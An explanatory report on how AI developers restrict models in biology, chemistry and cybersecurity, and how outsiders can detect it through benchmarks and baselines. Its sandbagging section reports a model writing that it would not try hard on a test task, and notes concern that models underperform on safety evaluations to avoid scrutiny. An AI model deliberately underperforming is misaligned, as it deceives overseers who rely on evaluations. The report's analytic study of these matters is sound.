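# Whether AI developers deliberately weaken models in particular scientific fields, and how outsiders could tell

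## What counts as deliberately weakening a model in one field?

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes limit what a model can do in one field and leave its other abilities alone. They usually do this in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where knowledge is often dual use, meaning that the same facts can help a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a weapon. A capability restriction is any deliberate step by a developer that lowers what users can get from a model in a chosen field. A model that is poor at chemistry only because its developer trained it badly does not count. A developer can impose a restriction by changing the model itself or by placing software between the model and the user.

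Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, offers an unusually clear example. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests, risks and safeguards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at release, reports that the two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can use Fable 5, but extra safeguards block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. The November 2026 versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two names and invites organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos.

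### Where a restriction can enter

A developer first trains a model to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. The model gains most of its knowledge during this stage, called pretraining. In post-training, the developer uses worked examples, practice tasks and ratings of answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant. The finished model runs on servers, where it receives the developer's standing instructions with each request, and other programs can check its inputs and outputs.

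A developer can restrict a field at any of these points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists biology safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The taxonomy separates safeguards that change the model from those that only filter or monitor its inputs and outputs.

A developer can intervene earliest by filtering the training data, removing documents on a subject so that the model does not learn it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering substantially lowered models' scores on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge while preserving their general knowledge. Later in training, the developer chooses which tasks the model practises, and can leave out protein design, for example, while including plenty of programming. Unlearning is further training intended to remove knowledge that a model already has. Refusal training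 leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests.

Once the model is running, the developer can add instructions to a request or use steering, which means changing the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to change its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers steered Mythos 5 to weaken the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, several kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, at a steering strength that did negligible damage to output quality. So steering can shift one kind of behaviour without obvious harm to the rest. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the system card's original wording, which listed steering and altered prompts among the methods behind Anthropic's short-lived hidden limits on AI-development work.

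Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems around the model that read requests or answers and flag those in a restricted category. After a flag, the service can openly decline to answer (a refusal) or have a less capable model answer instead (fallback). A flag on a harmless request is a false positive. Developers can also lift restrictions for vetted users through trusted access programmes. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 developers relied more on measures around the deployed model than on filtering and unlearning, because they could implement and assess the former more reliably.

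A student might ask why the flu vaccine needs a new formula almost every year. The question is harmless and textbooks answer it, but it involves how a virus changes. If a developer had restricted the model in virology, the student would probably see one of the following.

| Where the restriction enters | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Data filtering or unlearning | A vague or mistaken answer in the model's usual tone, with no notice |
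| Choice of training tasks | Probably a good answer, since the textbook knowledge is still there; the gap would show in harder work, such as designing a vaccine |
| Refusal training | A polite refusal in the model's own words |
| Steering or added instructions | A thinner or less accurate answer than the model could give, with no notice unless the developer adds one |
| Classifier with refusal | No answer, and perhaps the name of the restricted category |
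| Classifier with fallback | An answer from a weaker model, which for this question is likely to be good enough |
| Limits on access | A full answer for a vetted user, and one of the outcomes above for everyone else |

In the Claude apps, a notice tells the user that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers also read files, search results and saved memories, so a virology paper attached to the chat could set off a block that the student's own question would not. By default, programmers who use the model through the API, which lets other software send it requests, receive a refusal with a category such as "bio" and have to request fallback if they want it, according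 to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Whether the classifier would flag the flu question depends on the date, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and narrowed the classifier in August 2026, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### Cannot, will not, replaced, never taught

A poor answer about flu has at least four possible explanations, and from the student's chair they can be hard to tell apart.

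The model may be unable to answer because the subject is too hard for it, because unlearning has removed the knowledge, or because its training data never covered the subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, created the third situation by training some protein language models without any viral proteins. Such models learn patterns in chains of amino acids much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The larger filtered models did worse on viral proteins than models trained on the full data. Further training on the missing virus families restored almost all of the lost performance, so the filtered models had been capable of learning virology.

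A chatbot can withhold an answer it is able to give, usually by refusing the request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that specialised biology models do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse requests, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model. Refusal therefore cannot explain a protein model's bad prediction about a virus.

Finally, a different model may have written the answer. In Anthropic's API, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself return the same "refusal" code, and only a separate field shows which classifier, if any, was responsible. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn programmers that statistics recorded under the model they requested will be wrong whenever fallback occurred. After one fallback, Anthropic's service can also send later requests in the same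 conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later responses name the model that wrote them but have no switch marker, because the switch happened in an earlier turn. A researcher who asks one virology question and then tests the model on statistics in the same conversation could therefore be measuring the weaker model.

Testers use elicitation to find out whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to get the best performance a model is capable of. Testers commonly use a helpful-only model, which is a version trained without refusals. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its automated tests on known biological weapons, because refusals lower the ordinary version's scores on some of those tests. Ordinary customers have no helpful-only version to compare with, so they can use only prompts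 and tools.

### Silent limits, missing abilities and sandbagging

A restriction is announced or silent depending on what the user can see when it acts. Silent degradation makes answers worse without any notice to the user at that point. A sentence in a long technical document doesn't alert the person reading the answer, which is why the limits on AI-development work in June 2026 could be both disclosed and hidden. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had already listed "tar pitting" among possible biology safeguards. In this technique, the system detects harmful use and then gives slow, useless or wrong answers so that the user does not notice the intervention. The Forum marked it as experimental or proposed, so the listing is not evidence that any member had deployed it. The Forum also warned that a wrongly flagged scientist could be badly misled. After a refusal, that scientist would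 at least know to look elsewhere.

Removing an ability also differs from declining to build it. The two may look the same to users, but declining to build an ability is much harder to call a restriction, since every developer leaves things out, often because of cost or lack of interest. Data filtering aimed at virology clearly counts as deliberate weakening. Spending the training budget on programming instead of protein design counts only if the developer did so to keep the model weak at protein design, and outsiders rarely know whether that was the reason.

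Leaving a task out of training also doesn't guarantee that a model will be unable to do it. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that it had not explicitly trained its models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models still beat specialised protein models at the task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this can happen because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into an ability that was not itself in the training data.

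A model may also weaken its own performance. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability, whether the developer or the model itself is the cause. Anthropic is mainly concerned that a model might underperform in a safety test to avoid the extra scrutiny or safeguards that a strong result would bring. For Mythos 5, it had another model grade 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a low threshold. In two of them, the helpful-only version, which Anthropic had trained to help with everything, was given a task about evading the screening of DNA orders and wrote in its reasoning that it did not intend to try very hard at the evasion. Anthropic had not intended this reluctance, but it could not establish that the resulting work was any worse, and it found no concerning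 case in the final Mythos 5. A model can therefore score low in a sensitive field because it chose to hold back, even if its developer did not set out to weaken it there.

### The baseline problem

Whether a model counts as weakened can depend on what it is compared with. In Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical command-line tasks, while Mythos 5, the unrestricted version of the same model, scores 88.0%. The safeguards therefore appear to lower Fable 5's score by almost four points. In 20.9% of attempts, Fable 5 triggered a safeguard and the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task. But Opus 4.8, the previous generally available model, scores 82.7% on its own, so a customer upgrading from it to Fable 5 still gets a higher-scoring model. Fable 5 also scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (83.4%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.7%), although those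 two figures come from runs with different supporting software.

The twin is the best of these baselines because the two products differ only in the restriction. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any filtering or unlearning during training would affect both equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

To measure the effect of a restriction made in training, someone has to train a second model without it. Maiwald and colleagues did this at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). One of their tests measured how well the models' rankings of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the largest model, filtering all viral proteins out of the training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and left performance on other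 proteins roughly the same.

Their figures also show that comparing a model with its predecessor can mislead. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. Someone who had only the filtered models would have seen the larger one do better on viruses and might have concluded that nobody had held it back. Outsiders usually have no unfiltered version for comparison. Evo 2, for example, was trained on genomes, but its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Other researchers have since improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it further on excluded genomes, but, as Maiwald and colleagues note, nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter.

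Rival models are the easiest baseline to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because they differ in size, data and training, and their developers may have restricted the same field. If every leading model is equally cautious about virology, none of them will stand out in a comparison.

### Preventing misuse and protecting a commercial position

Developers usually justify restrictions in biology by citing the danger of misuse. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful work is hard to tell from useful work. Its example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked work on venom would also block some drug research like this.

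The other motive is commercial. A company that sells access to its best model has an interest in stopping rivals from using that model to catch up. Anthropic's limits on help with building frontier language models show how closely this motive can be tied to safety. In the system card, Anthropic says it fears speeding up other developers whose systems would pose similar risks, possibly without comparable safeguards. In its documentation for programmers, Anthropic describes the same category as help with "the development of competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic also calls the first version of these limits "competitive use safeguards" in the heading of the system card's section on their welfare effects.

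The two accounts are compatible. Blocking such requests slows careless and careful rivals alike, and it also protects Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's safeguard against distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's outputs, can likewise serve both purposes. Anthropic warns that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards, but distillation would also give competitors the results of expensive research. The definition of a capability restriction therefore leaves out motive. Outsiders may be able to establish that a developer has limited a model in a field, but they cannot tell from a blocked request which motive was stronger.

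## How do developers restrict biology and chemistry, and what do scientists lose?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its safety classifiers blocked almost every question about biology. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged biology and chemistry questions instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this was supposed to be safe because Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The arrangement therefore protects the public only to the extent that the fallback model is worse at dangerous biology, and that same weakness makes the model less useful to scientists with legitimate questions.

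Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that under 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard. That average covers all users, including programmers who never ask about biology, so a biologist could expect a far higher rate.

### What a flagged scientist sees

After the Claude apps switch a flagged question to Opus, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. A biologist who asks about a toxin and then wants help with a statistics script in the same conversation will get both answers from Opus. Switching back may not work, because the original question is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. Opus also has its own safety systems, so the fallback request can fail too.

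If a programmer using the API has not set up a fallback model, a blocked request returns the usual success code (200), with the reason the model stopped in a separate field. Software that checks only the code could mistake the block for an empty answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to the fallback model appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer text, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

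A wrongly flagged biologist may also have to pay for the blocked request. Anthropic charges for biology requests blocked before the model writes anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic also charges for the Opus answer at Opus's rates, minus a credit for processing the conversation a second time.

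Scientists can't avoid these restrictions by choosing a product made for laboratories. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* describes an app with built-in scientific databases and tools, but the app runs on the same models with the same safeguards.

### Why the safeguards catch harmless questions

Anthropic says it restricts Fable 5 in biology because the model is good enough at it to be dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. According to the company's tests, it could also give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic cited a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

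These are largely a company's findings about its own product, and most outsiders can't repeat the tests because they have no unrestricted version. The findings are a reason to restrict advanced work, but they don't explain why the safeguards blocked questions as basic as what a prion is when The Verge tried Fable 5. Prions, which cause mad cow disease, are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Any textbook on infectious disease covers them.

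Anthropic's method of building classifiers offers a better explanation. The company first writes rules, which it calls a constitution, for what the classifier should block and allow. It then produces training examples from those rules, trains the classifier on them and tests the result. It also adds a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to restricted ones. This margin was very wide at launch, and Anthropic says that narrowing it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company released the model before it had a classifier that could reliably tell a request to define a prion from a worrying one, and it probably never thought the definition itself was dangerous.

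Even a much better classifier would flag many innocent people, because so few biology questions come from malicious users. Suppose ten requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless requests, or a thousand for every malicious one. These numbers are invented, but any rare threat produces a similarly lopsided result. Anthropic accepts these false alarms because it thinks a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Whether they are justified depends on how likely a malicious user is to succeed and how much the stronger model would improve their chances. Anthropic's August explanation gives no figure for either.

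Research requests are harder to classify as safe or dangerous than textbook questions because the same work can lead to a medicine or a poison. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from snake venom. The venom can kill by making blood pressure crash, but a controlled version of the same effect treats hypertension. A chemist asking which part of a venom lowers blood pressure most would write much the same request for either purpose. Live vaccines raise a similar difficulty because making one requires growing the pathogen. People who intend harm can also describe their work as ordinary research.

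A classifier's only input is the conversation and any attached material. However well Anthropic trains it, it will either block some drug research or let some dangerous work through, and Anthropic has chosen to block the research.

### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained it. It released the new version on 6 August, starting with its own apps and developer platform. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology.

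In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework should now reach Fable 5 far more often, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design remain largely restricted. Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

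The 85% figure therefore means little for a working biologist. If fallbacks fell from 100 before the update to 15 after it, all 15 could be research requests, and the classifier could still be blocking every research request it blocked before. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, supports this reading. It describes the 85% as a fall in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and adds that research and development in the life sciences will still go to Opus. The percentage also doesn't show how many biology questions the classifier flags overall, because it gives only the change from a very high starting point.

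Anthropic has published less about chemistry than about biology. Its help page includes chemistry among the subjects where questions fall back to Opus 5, but the only guide to which chemistry questions might be affected is the list of topics under biology, such as toxicology and drug design. A chemist working on battery materials can't tell from that list whether the safeguards are likely to affect their work.

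### How much worse is the substitute?

Anthropic's system card for the June models allows a rough estimate, because it gives scores for both Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Opus 4.8, the original fallback. The last column below shows how many more failures a user would get from Opus 4.8, assuming each score is the percentage of tasks done correctly.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Additional failures |
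|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench (hard biology problems) | 46.1 | 40 | 6.1 | 11% |
| Structural biology | 87.2 | 79.0 | 8.2 | 64% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 59.6 | 7.1 | 21% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1 | 86.2 | 3.9 | 39% |

The score gaps are modest, and a student would rarely notice them, but they matter more to someone who relies on the model for many tasks in a row. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, Opus 4.8 fails 21 of every 100 tasks, while Mythos 5 fails about 13.

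These gaps limit the loss only if the fallback model answers fully. Let M be the unrestricted model's score, O the fallback model's score, and r the share of flagged tasks on which the fallback gives no usable answer. If the classifier flags every task, and the unanswered ones are neither easier nor harder than the rest, the user's score falls from M to (1 − r) × O. The loss is then:

M − O + r × O

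In structural biology, the loss is 8.2 points if Opus 4.8 declines no tasks (r = 0). If it declined one task in ten, the loss would nearly double, to 16.1 points. An API customer who has not set up fallback loses all 87.2 points (r = 1). If the classifier flags only a quarter of the tasks in a project, the loss is about a quarter as large.

Long projects can suffer more than the formula implies, because an analysis that stops at the eighth of ten steps may be worthless even if the model did the first seven well. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* says users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards while Anthropic was still tuning them, and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

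Test questions with known answers may also fail to measure the abilities scientists would most like to use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein design tools and asked it to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, as many modern medicines do. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly half the designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. On three targets, the designs bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in public competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, although for one of these Anthropic left out an entry that bound a different part of the target about as tightly. Molecular design is one of the restricted subjects, so a scientist with an ordinary Fable subscription could not use Fable for this work.

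The scientist could still get useful help. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August, presents results obtained with a mixture of Mythos and Opus models, so Opus can contribute to serious protein work. But Anthropic didn't publish an Opus score alongside the Mythos 5.1 binder results, and without one outsiders can't tell how much of that success an ordinary user would miss.

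### Complaints, and access for vetted scientists

In *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the trade site pharmaphorum reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions and noted that Anthropic was promoting the model as a tool for drug discovery. A pharmaceutical company that bought a subscription after reading the announcement would have found that Fable 5 passed much of that work to an older model. The Next Web quoted an observer's joke that even after the August update, the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. The joke shows how annoyed people were, but it is poor evidence of what the new classifier blocked.

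Anthropic has largely conceded the complaint. It wrote in August that it had known the launch settings would frustrate legitimate biologists, but had gone ahead because misuse could be catastrophic. Later that month it announced more support for scientists, including up to $50,000 in credits per research project. It also said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models for now, so the credits would not give them access to its strongest model.

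Anthropic's longer-term answer is trusted access, which means checking who is asking, since a request for help with venom can look the same from a drug developer and a poisoner. The company set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In September it offered them Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Even approved users remained subject to all the other safeguards. By the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply.

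Verification shifts the loss onto people who can't easily pass it. In September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad. Government decisions had already interrupted access once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists an announcement that Mythos 5 had become unavailable and a later one that export controls had been lifted, after which Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. A laboratory planning a two-year project around such a model has to allow for another interruption. Students and independent researchers may also struggle to qualify for a programme built around professional work and vetted organisations.

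### Where Fable 5.2 stands

Fable 5.2 works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology questions go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, and API customers still have to set up fallback themselves.

Researchers may now lose more when they are sent to a fallback model, however, because the main model has improved a great deal since August while the fallback for biology has stayed the same. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured 29.0% for Opus 5 and now reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2. The test covers more than biology, so the gap may be different in virology or toxicology. But if it is similarly large in those fields, a flagged researcher now loses far more than the gaps of four to eight points from June suggest.

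On the same test, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, only 0.7 points above Fable 5.2. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The restriction barely changes a score averaged over many kinds of science, but a virologist might encounter it far more often than an astronomer would.

Anthropic's latest protein design results are more encouraging for biologists. Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% at designing binders, and Opus 5.5 scores 82.6% with its safeguards off. But flagged Fable questions go to the older Opus 5, which has no score in the comparison. Anthropic could reduce the loss by making Opus 5.5 the fallback. However, a fallback model that is almost as good at biology would also be almost as useful to someone making a weapon, so Anthropic would have to rely much more on that model's own safeguards.

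### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a different method. The company trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, it trains them to give the general public high-level answers without step-by-step instructions or help with laboratory problems. The idea is that an expert can still use the general explanation, but a novice can't turn it into a working procedure.

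This approach avoids the abrupt switch to another model, but it can make the restriction harder to notice. Claude users see the name of the substitute model, whereas OpenAI's post doesn't mention telling users when an answer leaves out details the model could have given. A scientist who receives a vague reply about a failed experiment might reasonably conclude that the model doesn't know the answer. OpenAI announced the policy publicly, but a particular answer would still count as silent degradation if it didn't mention that something was missing.

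OpenAI also runs monitors across its products that block responses they flag as unsafe. A block triggers an automated review and possibly a human one. The company can suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police. It had already applied early versions of these measures to models such as o3, even though it rated them below "High", its danger threshold for biology. A model reaches that level when it could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat.

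The post dates from June 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so it is a better guide to the company's reasoning than to how a current OpenAI model will answer a given question. Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices don't show what Google, Meta and xAI restrict in their current models.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and it also offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. For its trusted access programme in biology, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation. Their research must also fit the institution's mission. A university virology department could probably meet these conditions, but a retired virologist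 working alone would have trouble with most of them.

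## Have developers weakened models during training?

The blocks on biology in Fable 5 operate outside the model, so Anthropic can lift them for a vetted customer without retraining it. A limit trained into the weights affects everyone who uses the model. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed an attempt at such a limit, writing in a parenthesis that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Differential capability reduction means training intended to lower a model's ability in one field while keeping it in others.

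A week earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than Opus 4.7 and available only to selected organisations. Anthropic wanted to test its new cybersecurity classifiers on less capable models, starting with Opus 4.7, before widely releasing models as capable as Mythos Preview. A classifier failure does less harm when the underlying model is not very good at hacking.

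The announcement doesn't describe the method. Anthropic might have removed documents about hacking from the training data, left out security exercises, or trained the finished model to do worse at such exercises. The word "experimented" also leaves open whether the method worked.

If the training did weaken the model, security professionals would be the most affected. Anthropic invited them to join a Cyber Verification Program, which exempts approved users from some of the classifiers. But approval can't restore an ability that training has removed from the weights, so penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, would still get the weaker model after passing the checks.

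### Lowering an ability and declining to train it

Anthropic took a different approach with its next two Opus models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks" and had done the same with Opus 4.8.

A rough formula helps to separate the two acts. Suppose a model's ability at cybersecurity is

G + P − R

where G is what carries over from general skill at programming and reasoning, P is what the model gains from practising security tasks, and R is whatever deliberate reduction takes away. Real training doesn't add up this neatly. Still, Anthropic's remark about Opus 4.7 concerns R, while its statement about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 means that P is close to zero.

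The difference matters more with each new model. Developers work hard to raise G, and withholding security practice does not lower it. To keep cyber ability flat while everything else improved, a developer would have to increase R each time.

Whether withholding practice counts as a capability restriction depends on the developer's reason, so Anthropic's wording matters. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, which could describe a simple lack of interest. In the launch post's discussion of safety, it used the phrase "intentionally avoided", which describes a decision. On that evidence, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both count. Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same summer, is less clear. Anthropic described it as not optimised for cyber capabilities and attributed any skill it had to general ability, but neither statement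 describes a decision to hold it back.

The system card for Opus 4.8, published in May, has a section on training and a chapter on cybersecurity. Anthropic did not mention withholding anything in either, so someone who relied on the card would have had no reason to think the cyber scores reflected a choice about training.

It is also unclear what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. Finding the memory error that makes a program crash can be debugging or vulnerability research, depending on whether someone wants to fix the program or break into it. A model trained on a lot of debugging will therefore pick up some of the skill needed to find vulnerabilities. Avoiding security tasks also does not remove security documents from the training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on public web pages, which include decades of writing about software flaws, and it reports no step to remove that writing.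 The training data therefore probably included a lot about hacking, even though Opus 5 was not trained to practise it.

### Did Opus 4.7 come out weaker?

CyberGym is the obvious benchmark to check for signs of weakening. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model receives a description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to trigger it. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 succeeded on 73.1% of tasks at the first attempt and Mythos Preview on 83.1%, according to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card.

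That ten-point gap is weak evidence of deliberate weakening. Opus 4.7's predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 73.8%, already 9.3 points behind Mythos Preview, and Anthropic mentions no reduction for Opus 4.6 in its announcement.

A comparison with Opus 4.6 is more informative, because a newer model would normally do better. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming, scoring 70% on CursorBench, a test run by the maker of a coding tool, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6. But its score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, was nearly the same as its predecessor's, at 0.7 points lower. Training that successfully reduced cyber capabilities relative to others would produce this pattern.

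But 0.7 points is about ten tasks out of 1,507. If each task is an independent trial, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points and the difference between them has one of about 1.6, so the two models are statistically tied. The Opus 4.6 score also depends on the test's settings. Anthropic originally reported 66.6%, then raised it to 73.8% after changing the settings to draw out more of the model's cyber ability. That change moved the score by ten times the gap between the models. Anyone who compared Opus 4.7 with the old figure would have concluded that it had improved by 6.5 points.

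Other tests are also inconclusive. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, relays results from the model's system card. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 96% on Cybench, an older set of security puzzles that left almost no room to improve. In a test where models attack a version of the Firefox browser with known flaws, Opus 4.7 got partway to a working attack in 45.2% of attempts, against 22.8% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic later gave a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, which is still well above the Opus 4.6 result. The two models completed the attack in only 1.2% and 0.8% of attempts.

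One test shows no progress, while another shows a good deal. Anthropic may have reduced the ability slightly, reduced only parts of it, or failed to reduce it at all. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic hasn't published results for a matched copy of the model trained without the experiment.

The next model, Opus 4.8, scored 78.8% on CyberGym, a rise of 5.7 points. That could be general progress (a higher G in the formula), but it could also be partly the result of Anthropic dropping whatever it had tried on Opus 4.7 (a lower R). The score gives only the total, so it doesn't help much in separating the two.

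### Opus 5 improved without the training

The results for Opus 5 are much more striking. Anthropic built the main test on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continuously feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. The model gets a starting point in a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. The test has about 830 starting points from 228 projects, and each starting point has at least one input known to cause a crash. A model scores 0.2 for causing a crash that exposes a memory error and more for gaining greater control over the program, up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, which Anthropic counts as a complete exploit.

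Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, a difference of about five targets. But Opus 5 produced 4 complete exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at turning them into attacks.

Most of the other tests in the card show differences in the same direction. Anthropic ran all the tests with its safeguards off, so the differences come from the models, not classifiers.

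| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits (about 830 targets) | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits (250 attempts) | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: average stages reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

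The split of 4 to 13 is weak evidence on its own. If the two models were equally good at exploits, a result at least that lopsided would still occur about one time in twenty. The Firefox test produced far more successes. In that test, Mythos 5 turned 98% of its partial successes into complete exploits and Opus 5 turned 60% of its own, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the near-tie at finding flaws may overstate Opus 5's ability. Mythos Preview scored above zero on 76.7% of the same OSS-Fuzz targets, so three strong models finished within four points of each other. The remaining fifth of the targets may be so hard that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Opus 5 card because that test had stopped distinguishing between strong models.

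Outside testers saw a smaller gap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early versions of Opus 5 attack simulated company networks, and Anthropic reprints its findings. The institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they were inside. On a harder network that no model had fully solved, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. These simulations test whether a model can move from machine to machine through outdated software and reused passwords, so they provide little evidence of how well it can write a new exploit for a browser.

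### What the gap can't show

Withheld training could explain the exploit gap, but other explanations fit Anthropic's numbers just as well. Without that training, a model could still use general skill to find flaws, since this resembles ordinary debugging, but it might struggle to write exploits, which takes specialised techniques it might need to practise.

Mythos 5 belongs to a more powerful and more expensive class of model than Opus 5, so the two differ in more than security training. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, costs twice as much as Opus 5. When Opus 4.7 came out, thezvi attributed Mythos Preview's unusually high general capability to its larger size. A bigger model may be better at long, delicate tasks such as exploit writing. The launch post for Opus 5 doesn't state how much security training Mythos 5 had. If it had little, that training doesn't explain the gap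 between the two models.

Anthropic has published no results for an otherwise identical copy of Opus 5 that did train on cyber tasks. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 wouldn't work as a substitute, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it the cyber training it missed.

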